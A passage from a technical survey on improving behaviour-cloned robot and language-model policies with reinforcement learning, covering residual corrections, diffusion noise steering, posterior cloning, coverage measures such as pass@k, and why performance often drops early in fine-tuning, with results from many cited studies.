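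On a pick-and-place task, the full method succeeded 81.3 percent of the time. Dropping the real-data loss from reward training cut success substantially, and using no real data in either stage cut it to 6.3 percent. With real data but no simulated demonstrations, the policy had learned almost nothing after three million steps of simulated practice, because it started with too little skill in the simulator to find the reward.

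These methods require designers to keep the demonstrations and choose how much they count in training. Designers can use a cloning loss without changing every weight. For OpenVLA, Shi and colleagues trained small matrices added to the network (a technique called LoRA), and for $\pi_{0.5}$ they trained only the part that generates actions.

### Adding a bounded correction

A clone that fails at inserting a peg may be only a few millimetres off. Yuan and colleagues leave such a clone untouched and train a small second network, a *residual policy*, to correct its actions:

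$$a=\pi_{\text{clone}}(s)+\alpha\,\delta(s),\qquad -1<\delta_i(s)<1 .$$

The constant $\alpha$ limits the correction. In a task where the robot stacks one cube on another, $\alpha$ is 0.03, so if the clone commands a movement of 0.40, the combined policy can command anything between 0.37 and 0.43.

At first the residual network outputs near-random corrections, and even small ones can spoil a precise task. The robot therefore applies the correction with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise follows the clone alone. Over the first $H$ steps of practice, $\varepsilon$ rises steadily from 0 to 1. Most early attempts use mainly the clone's own actions, so some still succeed and the critic can learn from them.

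The method does not need to use the reward to adjust the clone itself, so it works with designs that gradients cannot fully adjust. One clone in the experiments, a Behavior Transformer, first picks a cluster of similar actions and then a small offset from the cluster's centre. The clusters come from a sorting procedure that has no gradient, so ordinary fine-tuning can adjust only the offset. On eight simulated tasks, this clone's success rate ranged from 15 percent (inserting a peg with 3 mm of clearance) to 78 percent (opening a door). With corrections, it rose to nearly 100 percent on all eight, and the movements stayed smooth.

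Both restraints mattered. Setting $\alpha$ too small lowered the final success rate, and setting it too large slowed learning. Setting $H$ too short could make training fail completely. An earlier version of residual learning with neither restraint did badly with the Behavior Transformer, even though the clone was frozen, and its corrections were often larger than the actions they were meant to correct.

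Training took many steps, all in simulation. For the peg task, the gradual introduction alone lasted 8 million steps. But on Transport, a two-arm task, Yuan and colleagues report passing 80 percent success after about 4 million steps, compared with about 16 million for DPPO. Part of that difference may be because they ended each attempt as soon as it succeeded, which Ren and colleagues did not. The large clone must still run at every step, which is slow if it is a diffusion policy.

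### Choosing the noise

Reward training can change a diffusion policy's actions by changing the noise the policy starts from. With a suitable sampler, this noise $w$ is the only random part of the process, so the same state $s$ and noise always give the same action, $a=\pi_{\text{dp}}(s,w)$. Normally $w$ comes from a standard Gaussian. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) instead train a small network to output $w$ and leave the clone unchanged. They call this method diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL).

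The clone from the first section lifts a shirt gently 80 percent of the time and tugs it 20 percent of the time. If it is a diffusion policy, about a fifth of its noise samples lead to a tug. A steering network can make every lift gentle by avoiding those samples, or make the clone always tug by picking only from them. But it cannot make the clone roll the shirt up if no noise sample leads to a roll.

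The learning algorithm treats the frozen clone as part of the environment. The steering network outputs $w$, the clone turns it into a movement, and the world returns a reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the steering network this way without access to the clone's weights, so a customer could steer a company's private model through an online interface.

Many different values of $w$ may lead to nearly the same action, and trying them all would waste practice. One version of DSRL therefore trains two critics. The first learns from the robot's experience how good each *action* is. The second learns how good each *noise value* is, by passing random noise through the clone and using the first critic's rating of the resulting action. It can then rate noise that the robot has never used. In a test on one simulated task, Wagenmaker and colleagues needed about twice as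 much practice without this arrangement. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) also uses it, for robots that move among people.

Their results on real arms came from very little practice:

| Clone and task | Practice attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task clone of 10 demonstrations: put a cube in a bowl | about 40 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
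| $\pi_0$, a VLA with 3.3 billion weights: switch on a toaster | 80 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| $\pi_0$: put a spoon on a plate | 65 | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The spoon result could be chance, but the other two gains are probably too large to be. On the cube task, a standard algorithm that learns from demonstrations and practice together, without starting from a cloned policy, never succeeded in its final test. Wagenmaker and colleagues report near-optimal results in simulation with a tenth to a fifth of the practice that DPPO and other methods needed.

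They also acknowledge that a clone trained on very narrow data might offer too few alternatives to choose from, and that they cannot tell in advance how far a given clone can improve. VLAs pose a practical difficulty because their noise can have many dimensions. $\pi_0$ generates 50 movements of 32 numbers each, so its noise has 1,600 dimensions. According to *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026), DSRL fails if it has to choose all of them, so in practice it chooses a short noise vector and repeats it for all 50 movements, which is unlike the noise used to train the clone. That paper proposes a simpler method of searching for a single noise vector that works well and using it in every state, which requires no new network.

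*OGPO* (2026), a paper on retraining the whole policy, compares its method with a strengthened version of DSRL. This version draws several noise candidates, keeps the one with the highest critic score, and adds a cloning loss on past successes.

### A small network on top of a large one

In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence (2026) also freeze the VLA, but they let a small network replace its actions outright. It is hard for a new network to learn to interpret camera images within a few hours of practice, so this one uses the VLA's internal representation of the scene, which is a long list of vectors. The team trains an encoder to compress the list into one short vector, the *RL token*, from which a decoder must be able to rebuild the list. The token should therefore keep most of the VLA's information about the scene.

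A small actor then receives the token, the positions of the robot's joints or grippers, and the chunk of actions $\tilde a$ that the VLA proposes. It outputs a chunk $a$ of its own, 10 movements long. A small critic $Q$ estimates how well that chunk will turn out, and training minimises

$$-Q(x,a)+\beta\,\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2 ,$$

where $x$ stands for the token and the joint data. The squared distance discourages the actor from straying far from the VLA's proposal, much as a KL penalty does. In fact, the KL divergence between two Gaussian policies with the same spread is proportional to the squared distance between their means. An actor that sees the proposal might simply copy it, so in a random part of each training batch the team replaces the proposal with zeros.

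The tests used four real tasks: driving in a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. Before reward training, the team adapted the VLA to each task with 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations. Reward training then took 400 to 1,000 attempts, or between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data. It focused on the 5 to 20 seconds of each task that need the most precision, and the VLA handled the rest. Success on the screw rose from 20 to 65 percent. On the charger and the Ethernet cable, where the VLA was already reliable, the robot completed the precise part about three times as fast.

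Half of the trained policy's Ethernet insertions were faster than any human demonstration. The VLA often approached the port, backed off and tried again. The trained policy pushed the plug in and, if it caught, kept pressing with a slight wiggle that was not in the demonstrations.

Xu and colleagues also tested their system on the Ethernet task with parts removed or replaced. Removing the squared-distance term hurt performance most. Replacing the token with features from an ordinary image-recognition network halved the number of insertions in a given time. The method still involves a human operator, who judges each attempt, can take over the controls, and decides during training when to hand control to the small actor.

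### Labelling experience

RECAP, the method Amin and colleagues used for the laundry robot in the first section, retrains the whole VLA without a policy gradient. It trains a critic on the robot's experience, which includes demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by people. The critic estimates the advantage of each action, and an action gets the label "good" if its advantage is above a threshold. The VLA then learns by ordinary supervised training to predict the recorded action *given the label*. When the robot is deployed, the VLA always receives the label "good".

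Bayes' rule shows why this improves the policy. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy that collected the data,

$$\pi(a\mid s,\text{good})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\Pr(\text{good}\mid s,a).$$

Suppose the robot shakes a crumpled shirt 20 percent of the time and drags it flat the other 80 percent. Suppose also that the critic labels 90 percent of the shakes and 10 percent of the drags as good. Good shakes then make up $0.2\times0.9=0.18$ of the data and good drags $0.8\times0.1=0.08$. A policy that imitates only the good actions shakes the shirt $0.18/0.26$, or 69 percent, of the time. The team can then collect new attempts with this policy and repeat the process.

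The real VLA also trains on the bad actions, under their own label, so it learns from failed attempts. In another part of the training, which *ExToken* describes, the model learns to predict actions without any label, as in plain cloning. None of this requires the probability of a finished action, so it avoids the difficulty that DPPO had to solve.

Engineers can also strengthen the label's effect when the robot acts, by pushing its actions further in the direction that the label "good" shifts them. Amin and colleagues warn that pushing hard drives the actions to extremes and makes the robot aggressive. According to Xu and colleagues, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time for making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. These tasks are much longer than most of those used to train the small add-on networks. But every round of RECAP requires collecting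 new data and retraining a model with billions of weights.

### Safety against room to improve

Freezing the weights and limiting the actions are separate choices, and the methods combine them differently:

| Method | What the reward changes | Which new actions it allows |
|---|---|---|
| DPPO | the whole policy, or a copy used for the last denoising steps | any, in small updates |
| DAPG and sim-real co-training | all or part of the policy | any, against the pull of the demonstrations |
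| RECAP | the whole policy, by supervised training | mainly those that already appear in the collected experience |
| RL Token | a small actor | any, at a cost that grows with distance from the clone's proposal |
| Policy Decorator | a small residual network | those within a fixed distance of the clone's action |
| DSRL | a small steering network | those that the clone produces from some noise |

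Freezing the original clone's weights keeps it intact, so operators can switch off the add-on and recover every old skill if the robot has to do another job. After full retraining, they would need a saved copy of the old model, and no single model would have both the old skills and the new one. Freezing gives much less protection while the add-on is running, since the unrestrained residual policies ruined the clone's behaviour without changing its weights.

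Limiting a policy's actions protects its behaviour during the task, but can also limit how well it can perform. On the Ethernet cable task, Xu and colleagues gave DSRL the same amount of data as their own method. The two had similar success rates, but DSRL sped up much less, which they attribute to its staying so close to the VLA. This comparison covers only one task and comes from the developers of the faster method. Holding the Gaussian furniture policy near its clone also lowered its success rate in simulation by 35 percentage points, although without that restraint the policy was useless on the real arm.

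A low performance ceiling matters only if training reaches it. With 40 attempts on a real arm, DSRL improved a poor clone to 9 successes out of 10, and it came close to the maximum on the simulated benchmarks. On those tasks, the clone could already produce the right movements, and its errors came mostly from selecting the wrong ones. The ceiling becomes a problem when a task requires a movement the clone would never make, such as the wiggle that frees a caught plug.

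## Which clones can reward improve?

Wagenmaker and colleagues' work on posterior behavioural cloning compared two clones trained on the same demonstrations of 16 simulated kitchen tasks. One succeeded in 22.2 percent of attempts and the other in 23.5 percent. Each clone then attempted each task 2,000 times, and a critic learned from the results to pick the best of several actions that the clone proposed at each step. This raised the first clone's success rate to 36.3 percent and the second's to 63.4 percent. Although their starting scores were similar, the second clone improved more because it proposed a wider range of actions in states where demonstrations were sparse.

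### Actions that the clone never tries

Reward training cannot reinforce an action that the clone never takes, or one so rare that it never turns up during practice.

Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore measure how well a clone covers what the demonstrator does. A policy $\pi$ has *demonstrator action coverage* with parameter $\gamma>0$ if, for every state and every action,

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\ge\;\gamma\,\pi_{\text{dem}}(a\mid s).$$

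With $\gamma=0.1$, the clone may need ten times as many tries as the demonstrator to produce a given action. This minimum requirement guarantees nothing about actions the demonstrator never takes, and it doesn't determine how much practice reward training will need.

Suppose a robot can grasp a mug in four ways, and the demonstrator used the handle all three times a certain state came up. Cloning by counting gives the handle grasp a probability of 1 and the other three a probability of 0. But a demonstrator who uses the handle 70 percent of the time, and each other grasp 10 percent of the time, would produce three handle grasps in a row about a third of the time. The clone's coverage, measured against that demonstrator, is zero because the clone never tries the other three grasps. If one of them makes the next step easier, practice will never reveal it.

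The alternative is to estimate the demonstrator's habits while allowing for what three examples leave open. Treat every possible set of four probabilities as equally likely beforehand, and average over them according to how well each explains the data. For $n_a$ examples of action $a$ out of $n$, with $A$ possible actions, this *posterior* estimate is

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{n_a+1}{n+A},$$

which gives 4/7, 1/7, 1/7 and 1/7. Its coverage of the 70 percent demonstrator is 0.82. After 300 handle grasps and no others, the same formula gives the handle 99 percent, so the estimate widens the choice only where data are scarce.

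A plain clone is most likely to miss needed actions in states that demonstrators visited only a few times. In a state with no demonstrations, the tabular clone picks at random, so it can try every action. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct a pair of tasks on which missing actions prevent further learning. If there are too few demonstrations, then at least half the time the clone's actions do not include those needed to match the demonstrator, and no number of practice attempts with the clone is enough to learn a near-optimal policy on both tasks.

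Making the clone act at random now and then lets it try actions the demonstrations missed, but it also adds random actions in states where the clone already acts correctly. In the earlier task of 20 steps with four actions each, a perfect clone that acted at random one step in ten would succeed only 21 percent of the time. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that on some tasks, if the noise is small enough to preserve plain cloning's performance guarantee, coverage shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\log T)/T$ for $T$ demonstrations, so finding a missed action takes longer as the number of demonstrations grows.

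Mixing a little of the posterior estimate into the clone avoids this and preserves the performance guarantee up to a constant factor. When the demonstrator rarely takes an action, the mixed policy needs roughly $A+H$ times as many tries to take it as the demonstrator does, where $H$ is the number of steps in the task. That factor hardly depends on the number of demonstrations, and no method with the same guarantee can reduce it much below $A$.

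### Posterior cloning on robots

A robot with cameras almost never sees exactly the same state twice, so it has no counts to put in the formula. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead measure how much the predictions of many networks differ. They train each network to predict the demonstrator's action, using a different resampled copy of the demonstration data in which some examples are repeated and others left out. Where the predictions differ, the data don't determine the action. The spread of the predictions in each state sets how much random noise to add to the demonstrated action, and an ordinary diffusion policy then learns from these noisy actions. About 100 networks worked best in one test, and too much noise hurt the policy both before and after practice.

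*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports that a single clone's actions cluster tightly, while the pooled actions of three clones spread much more widely, even when all three learn from identical data. Resampling the data for each clone therefore matters less than one might expect.

These are the average success rates on the 16 kitchen tasks, which come from a simulated benchmark called Libero:

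| Cloning method | Before practice | After 1,000 attempts per task | After 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.2% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Same noise in every state | 20.9% | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| Posterior | 23.5% | 55.1% | 63.4% |

The plain clone gained little from the second thousand attempts. Uniform noise helped considerably, though it slightly lowered the starting score. Noise placed where the data were uncertain helped more.

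Best-of-N picks among a clone's proposals and never changes the clone itself, so the table may exaggerate the benefit for methods that can change the policy. But DPPO, which retrains the policy's weights, also benefited. On one simulated task, it needed about half as much practice to reach 75 percent success when it started from the posterior clone. With DSRL, which chooses the clone's noise, the gains were large on the kitchen tasks but modest on two easier tasks.

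A wider choice of actions could help Best-of-N by giving the critic more varied experience to learn from, or by giving it better actions to choose from. To separate these effects, Wagenmaker and colleagues varied which clone gathered the experience and which proposed the actions in a simulated lifting task. With the plain clone in both roles, the success rate was 68.1 percent. When the posterior clone proposed the actions, the rate was 82.7 percent if the plain clone had gathered the experience and 81.3 percent if the posterior clone had. When the posterior clone gathered the experience and the plain clone proposed the actions, the rate was 29.4 percent. The benefit on this task therefore came from better actions to choose from.

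The team also tried the method on a real arm, with ten demonstrations of putting corn in a pot and 100 practice attempts per task. In 20 trials with the corn, the plain clone improved from 3 successes to 5, and the posterior clone from 7 to 13. At picking up a banana, which no demonstration showed, the plain clone improved from 2 to 10 and the posterior clone from 4 to 16. The posterior clone gained more on both tasks, but 20 trials are few, and it was already ahead before practice, which accounts for part of the final difference.

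### Where the demonstrations come from

Covering the demonstrator's behavior is of little use if the demonstrator never shows what the task requires. Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023) studied this in *PIRLNav* with a simulated robot that has to find an object, such as a bed or a plant, in an unfamiliar house. They collected demonstrations from people who steered the robot from its camera view, from a program that explored each house systematically until it saw the object and then went straight to it, and from a program that knew the map and always took the shortest path.

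They first cloned about 12 million steps from each source. To compare how well the clones responded to reward, they then chose versions that all succeeded about 48 percent of the time in the training houses, which meant stopping the other two clones early to match the shortest-path clone. The results in unfamiliar houses were:

| Demonstrator | Cloning all the data, no reward training | Matched clone after reward training |
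|---|---|---|
| People | 64.1% | 66.1% |
| Exploration program | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| Shortest-path program | 6.4% | 43.6% |

In unfamiliar houses, the matched clone of the exploration program was slightly ahead of the human clone before reward training and 15 percentage points behind after it. The shortest-path clone, after reward training, did well in the houses it had practised in and badly elsewhere. The shortest-path demonstrator already knows where the bed is and never searches for it, so its clone has no searching behaviour for the reward to strengthen. Ramrakhya and colleagues likewise credit the human demonstrations with teaching search strategies suited to the task.

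They also selected test episodes on which the human clone had failed every time. With reward training, the exploration clone's success rate on those episodes rose from 26.3 to 43.0 percent, while the human clone's rose from 0 to 57.2 percent. Some of the human clone's gain comes from the selection, because a policy that fails an episode once through bad luck will often succeed on another try.

Among clones of the same people, the starting score was a better guide to the final score. Reward training raised the success rate by about 10 points for a clone trained on 20,000 human demonstrations and by 6.3 points for one trained on 77,000, but the clone with more demonstrations still ended higher. The last 42,000 demonstrations added only 4 points to the final success rate, which may not justify the cost of collecting them.

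### Predicting the outcome for language models

Developers of language models often pick the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that scores best after supervised fine-tuning and train it further with rewards. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion weights, using more than a million GPU hours. They fine-tuned the models on worked solutions to mathematics problems, varying the number of examples and how often they were repeated in some runs, and the choice of examples, such as only the shortest, in others. They then rewarded the models for correct answers using GRPO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average score of a group of answers to the same problem.

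In one set of runs with Llama 3, accuracy after fine-tuning explained only 43 percent of the variation in accuracy after reward training. Repeating the same examples eight times instead of twice led to a better score before reward training but a visibly worse one afterwards. Models trained on the shortest solutions improved quickly during fine-tuning and then gained less from reward training. But with the same amount of computation, two passes through half the examples usually beat one pass through all of them, both before and after reward training.

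A better predictor was *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers to a problem is correct. Suppose one model always solves the same 30 percent of problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 30 percent of the time. Both have an accuracy, or pass@1, of 30 percent. With 64 tries per problem, the first model still solves 30 percent of the problems, but the second solves nearly all of them. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all wrong, so it can improve the second model on every problem but can't improve the first.

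Kang and colleagues also tried the model's loss on worked solutions held back from training, which rises when the model overfits. The table shows how well each measure ranked the models by their final accuracy, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship:

| What differed in fine-tuning | Model | Accuracy | Held-back loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and repetition of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
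| Number and repetition of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | n/a | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | n/a | 0.98 |

The lower rows have no entries for loss because models trained on different kinds of solutions have no common set on which to compare it. Accuracy was still somewhat useful, since a correlation of 0.7 separates most good starting points from bad ones. For a third model, Qwen3, the number of fine-tuning examples had almost no effect on final accuracy, and repeating the examples lowered it. All the tests used mathematics and GRPO. Measuring pass@64 requires at least 64 answers per problem.

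Experiments from 2026 show the same weak link between starting score and final score. In *PRIOR* (2026), three versions of a model that uses tools to answer questions about images started at 59.3, 47.4 and 43.5 percent and reached 67.7, 67.7 and 66.2 percent after reward training. In *PriFT* (2026), a modified form of fine-tuning called DFT produced a stronger start than standard SFT but a smaller gain from reward training.

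The clone still has to earn some reward to improve. In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026), reward stayed at zero when reward training started from a checkpoint 21 percent of the way through fine-tuning. When it started from the 43 percent checkpoint, reward began to rise for two of the three ways of presenting the problem to the model. A crude start can be enough, however. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a model fine-tuned on eight corrupted examples, which taught it only the form of an answer, reached 69.3 percent accuracy after reward training, compared with 35.0 percent for reward training alone.

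### Coverage and the training loss

Cloning minimises cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln\hat\pi(y\mid x)$ over the demonstrated answers $y$ to prompts $x$. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, show why a lower cross-entropy need not mean a better start. They define a *coverage profile* for whole answers,

$$\text{Cov}_N=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

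where $\pi_D$ is the distribution that produced the training data and $\hat\pi$ is the clone. Despite the name, a lower value is better, because it is the share of answers that the clone makes at least $N$ times too unlikely. If the data contain good answers often enough, a low value is necessary and sufficient for picking the best of about $N$ samples to succeed. For reward training proper, the link has support from experiments but no equally general proof.

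Cross-entropy and the KL divergence from the data to the clone differ only by a constant, and both are averages over answers. Such an average can hide what happens to rare answers, and it can also make a usable clone look hopeless. Suppose one answer in a thousand is of an unusual kind, and none of the 100 training examples includes it. A clone that sets each answer's probability to its frequency in the training examples gives this kind probability zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite even though the clone covers the other 99.9 percent of answers.

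Long answers cause a similar problem, because small errors on each token add up. Under a general bound, about $e^{\text{KL}/\varepsilon}$ samples suffice, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of reward. With a KL divergence of 5 nats and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$ samples. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage is often far better than this bound implies. If the network can represent the data distribution, coverage improves with more data at a rate that can avoid cross-entropy's dependence on answer length.

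This result is more encouraging than the impossibility result for plain cloning, but the two are compatible. The coverage profile lets the clone miss a small share of answers, whereas demonstrator action coverage requires every action in every state. If the task depends on a rare action missing from the data, a good coverage profile over the whole dataset does not help.

In an experiment with graph puzzles, the KL divergence improved throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage was the better predictor of pass@N for large $N$. Held-out loss was a successful predictor in the mathematics experiments, but those compared models that had repeated the same examples to different degrees, where overfitting both raised the loss and made the model a worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

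Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, compared fine-tuning methods on logic puzzles and found that pass@k for large $k$ also did not always predict how the methods would rank after reward training. One method trained only on tokens to which the model already assigned high probability. On a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, this method gave the best score before reward training and the worst afterwards.

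Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the examples and the answers the model writes during reward training. An example may contain a step that the model would almost never continue as the example does, so learning that step leads the model into answers it cannot finish. Their method, PEAR, gives a token less weight if the model is much less likely than the example's author to continue as the example does. For the same Qwen3 model, PEAR raised accuracy on logic games after reward training from 13.1 to 38.3 percent.

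### When to stop cloning

Robot policies lose coverage in the same way if cloning goes on too long. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) measured pass@k by returning a simulated robot to the same starting position $k$ times. As cloning continued, the average success rate kept rising or levelled off, but pass@k for large $k$ peaked earlier and then fell. The policies became more reliable from easy starting positions but stopped succeeding occasionally from hard ones.

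Overfitting appears to be the cause. The team trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of the same threading task. In states that were in neither set, the two policies' actions at first became more similar, then diverged as each policy fitted the details of its own data.

Measuring pass@k on a real robot would take far too many attempts, so Sun and colleagues propose a test that needs only held-out demonstrations. They sample many actions from each checkpoint and measure how far each action is from the demonstrator's. Late in cloning, the typical sample keeps getting closer to the demonstrator's action, but the closest samples get further away. They pick the checkpoint that best balances these two distances. For a real arm pushing a T-shaped block, this was epoch 46 of 200, which beat the final checkpoint by 10 percent on single attempts and 20 percent on pass@5.

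The checkpoints chosen this way also improved more with further training than final checkpoints with similar success rates. This held for residual corrections, retraining the whole policy on reward, and cloning the policy's own successes. On the threading task, cloning successes gave a success rate of 37.1 percent from the earlier checkpoint and 32.1 percent from the final one.

Sun and colleagues also tested posterior cloning. It raised pass@10 but lowered the ordinary success rate on some tasks, so the earlier finding that it doesn't hurt initial performance doesn't always hold. They suspect that some of the noisy actions no longer fit the scene in the camera image. Their alternative trains a generative model to produce new images and actions together, and it preserved coverage without lowering the ordinary success rate.

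Variety in a clone's actions can make it harder to improve with reward. *From Prior to Pro* (Sun and Song, 2026) compared clones of skilled demonstrators with clones of people of mixed ability on a two-arm transport task. The mixed-ability clone started with a higher success rate and proposed good actions more often, but after reward training it performed worse than the skilled clone. Its bad actions were also more varied, so the small corrective network had to fix many different mistakes rather than a few recurring ones. The best checkpoints came from the middle of cloning, when the policy still proposed good actions often but had already dropped many of its scattered bad ones. These measurements use a learned critic to identify good actions, so they are affected by the critic's errors.

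The best start also depends on how much practice is available. In a test with a VLA, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a cloned start gave a large early lead, but after a million steps it had fallen behind methods that used the demonstrations to guide reward training instead. The cloned start was weakest on tests that required different movements. Sun and colleagues found that on some tasks a much earlier checkpoint, with a lower success rate but higher pass@k, overtook the one their test had chosen, but only after a lot of practice.

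## Why does a cloned agent often get worse before it gets better?

Performance often falls in the first updates of reinforcement learning, and sometimes it never recovers. One cause is that the critic starts untrained, because cloning produces only a policy. Another is that the agent loses skills it needs in situations it isn't currently reaching. These problems need different remedies, and an agent with a properly trained critic can still lose most of the clone's skills.

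### The untrained critic

Suppose that a clone makes either a good run, which returns −1, or a bad run, which returns −2. The policy gradient weights each run by its return minus the critic's estimate:

| Run | Weight with the critic at 0 | Weight with the critic at −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (returns −1) | −1 | +0.5 |
| Bad (returns −2) | −2 | −0.5 |

If the critic predicts a return of 0, the update discourages both runs, the bad one more strongly. If it predicts −1.5, the update reinforces the good run and discourages the bad one.

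On average, the two critics nevertheless produce the same update. Let the clone choose the good run with probability $p=0.9$, and let a single adjustable score $z$ set this probability through $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A good run then changes $z$ in proportion to $1-p=0.1$ times its weight, and a bad run in proportion to $-p=-0.9$ times its weight. The average changes are

$$0.9(0.1)(-1)+0.1(-0.9)(-2)=0.09,$$
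$$0.9(0.1)(0.5)+0.1(-0.9)(-0.5)=0.09.$$

Shifting every weight by the same constant makes no difference on average, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the shifts cancel.

They may not cancel in a real batch. About 35 percent of batches of ten runs contain no bad run. In those batches, the update makes the good run less probable with the critic at 0 and more probable with the critic at −1.5. The variance of a single run's update is about 23 times as high with the critic at 0 as at −1.5, so an equally precise update needs about 23 times as many runs.

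Later batches don't necessarily undo the damage, because each update changes the policy that collects the next batch. When an update makes the sampled actions less likely, it makes other actions more likely, and the batch contains no evidence about those. If they include actions no demonstrator would take, the agent's errors can compound. A random change is also likely to harm a competent clone, because it has much more room to get worse than to improve.

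Larger batches reduce this noise. Many versions of PPO also subtract the batch's average advantage, which would fix the two-run example, and GRPO avoids critic errors because it has no critic. But a critic often does more than supply a baseline. In the laundry example, the critic's estimates gave a ten-step shake of the shirt an advantage of +40, whereas a critic that always outputs 0 would give it −10, the same as ten wasted steps. An untrained network's outputs can also differ arbitrarily between states, so the update can consistently favour a bad action, however large the batch.

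### The collapse of MimicBot

*MimicBot* (Pezzotti, 2021) describes a collapse of this kind in Blood Bowl, a board game that resembles American football. Neither side scored in any of 350,000 games between bots that moved at random, so trial and error is a poor way to start learning the game. Pezzotti therefore cloned a scripted bot, using 300,000 of its recorded decisions for training and another 100,000 to check the result. The clone beat a random bot in all 300 test games. It won 61 games against the script it had copied, drew 99 and lost 140.

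Pezzotti then trained the clone on reward with A2C, a policy-gradient method that uses a critic to estimate future reward. The clone played well at first but soon could neither win nor score. In Pezzotti's explanation, cloning had trained the policy, which chooses actions, but not the critic, and the policy deteriorated while the critic was still learning. The two also shared much of one network, so training the critic could disrupt the layers the policy used.

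The remedy was to alternate 40 reward updates with 40 cloning updates, each set using 200 decisions. After 12 million game steps, Pezzotti stopped the cloning updates, and the policy did not collapse. This version won 114 games against the script, drew 97 and lost 89.

The policy survived without cloning updates after the critic had had time to learn, which fits the critic explanation. But the cloning updates would also have protected the policy from other kinds of damage, so training the critic alone first would have been a more direct test.

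### A critic trained on the wrong data

Some agents start with a trained critic and still get worse. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy and a critic together on a fixed set of recorded attempts and their rewards. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when such an agent begins to practise without the recordings. On a simulated kitchen task, agents trained with two standard methods, CQL and IQL, fell to a success rate of almost zero and never recovered. An agent trained with a third method, CalQL, also fell but recovered, then hardly improved on its starting level.

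Zhou and colleagues trace the drop to the critic's estimates for unfamiliar actions. Methods such as CQL are designed to keep these estimates low, since the recordings contain no evidence that the actions are good. Once practice begins, the agent soon takes some of them. The critic learns by moving its estimate for each step towards the reward received plus its own estimate for the next step. Suppose the reward is 0 and both steps are really worth 10, but the critic puts the unfamiliar next step at 2. The update then pulls a correct estimate of 10 down towards 2, and later updates pass the error back to earlier steps. CQL and CalQL also keep lowering the estimates for unfamiliar actions during practice, and Zhou and colleagues call the result a downward spiral. The policy learns from the bad estimates before they recover.

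Mixing some of the recordings into each batch reduced the problem, and 25 percent helped more than 5 percent. But agents that kept training on the recordings improved more slowly later.

### Warming up the critic

For a plain clone with a policy-gradient method, the usual remedy has three steps:

1. Freeze the clone and let it make attempts. If the critic shares layers with the policy, freeze those too.
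2. Train only the critic, until it predicts the returns of these attempts reasonably well.
3. Release the policy at a very low learning rate and raise the rate gradually, while the critic continues to learn.

Ramrakhya and colleagues followed this pattern with their object-finding robot, training the critic alone before they gradually released the policy.

Zhou and colleagues use a related method, Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning (WSRL), for algorithms that learn repeatedly from a store of past experience. The frozen policy first adds 5,000 steps of experience to an empty store. The policy and critic then train on that store while the agent keeps adding new experience. During training, WSRL uses an ordinary algorithm that doesn't lower its estimates for unfamiliar actions, and it makes four updates per new step.

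Performance still dipped at the start but recovered quickly. WSRL usually learned at least as fast as methods that kept all the recordings. Without the warm-up, results in three environments were worse or much more variable. Filling the store with 5,000 recorded steps worked less well than collecting new ones, which suggests that the critic needs data from the policy it is about to improve. A plain clone has no critic, so it may need a much longer warm-up than these agents did.

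### Exploration noise

A trained critic doesn't always prevent a decline. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, trained policies to decide which of 51 power generators to run in each hour of a three-day period. They cloned a simple rule that switches on the cheapest generators first, and trained the critic on the rule's returns before starting PPO. The clone's schedules cost 3.8 percent more than the best possible ones. After a million steps of PPO with standard settings, that gap had grown to 30.9 percent, and the average number of generators running had risen from 13.8 to 23.3.

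During training, PPO sampled each generator's on-off decision independently, so needed generators sometimes went off by chance. Failing to supply one megawatt-hour cost \$12,533, while running a spare generator typically cost \$1,000 to \$3,000 an hour, so spares were a cheap way to guard against the policy's own randomness. To test this explanation, Pramita and O'Sullivan added random switching to the training of a policy that otherwise ran 15.0 generators on average, and it ended up running between 17.0 and 19.1.

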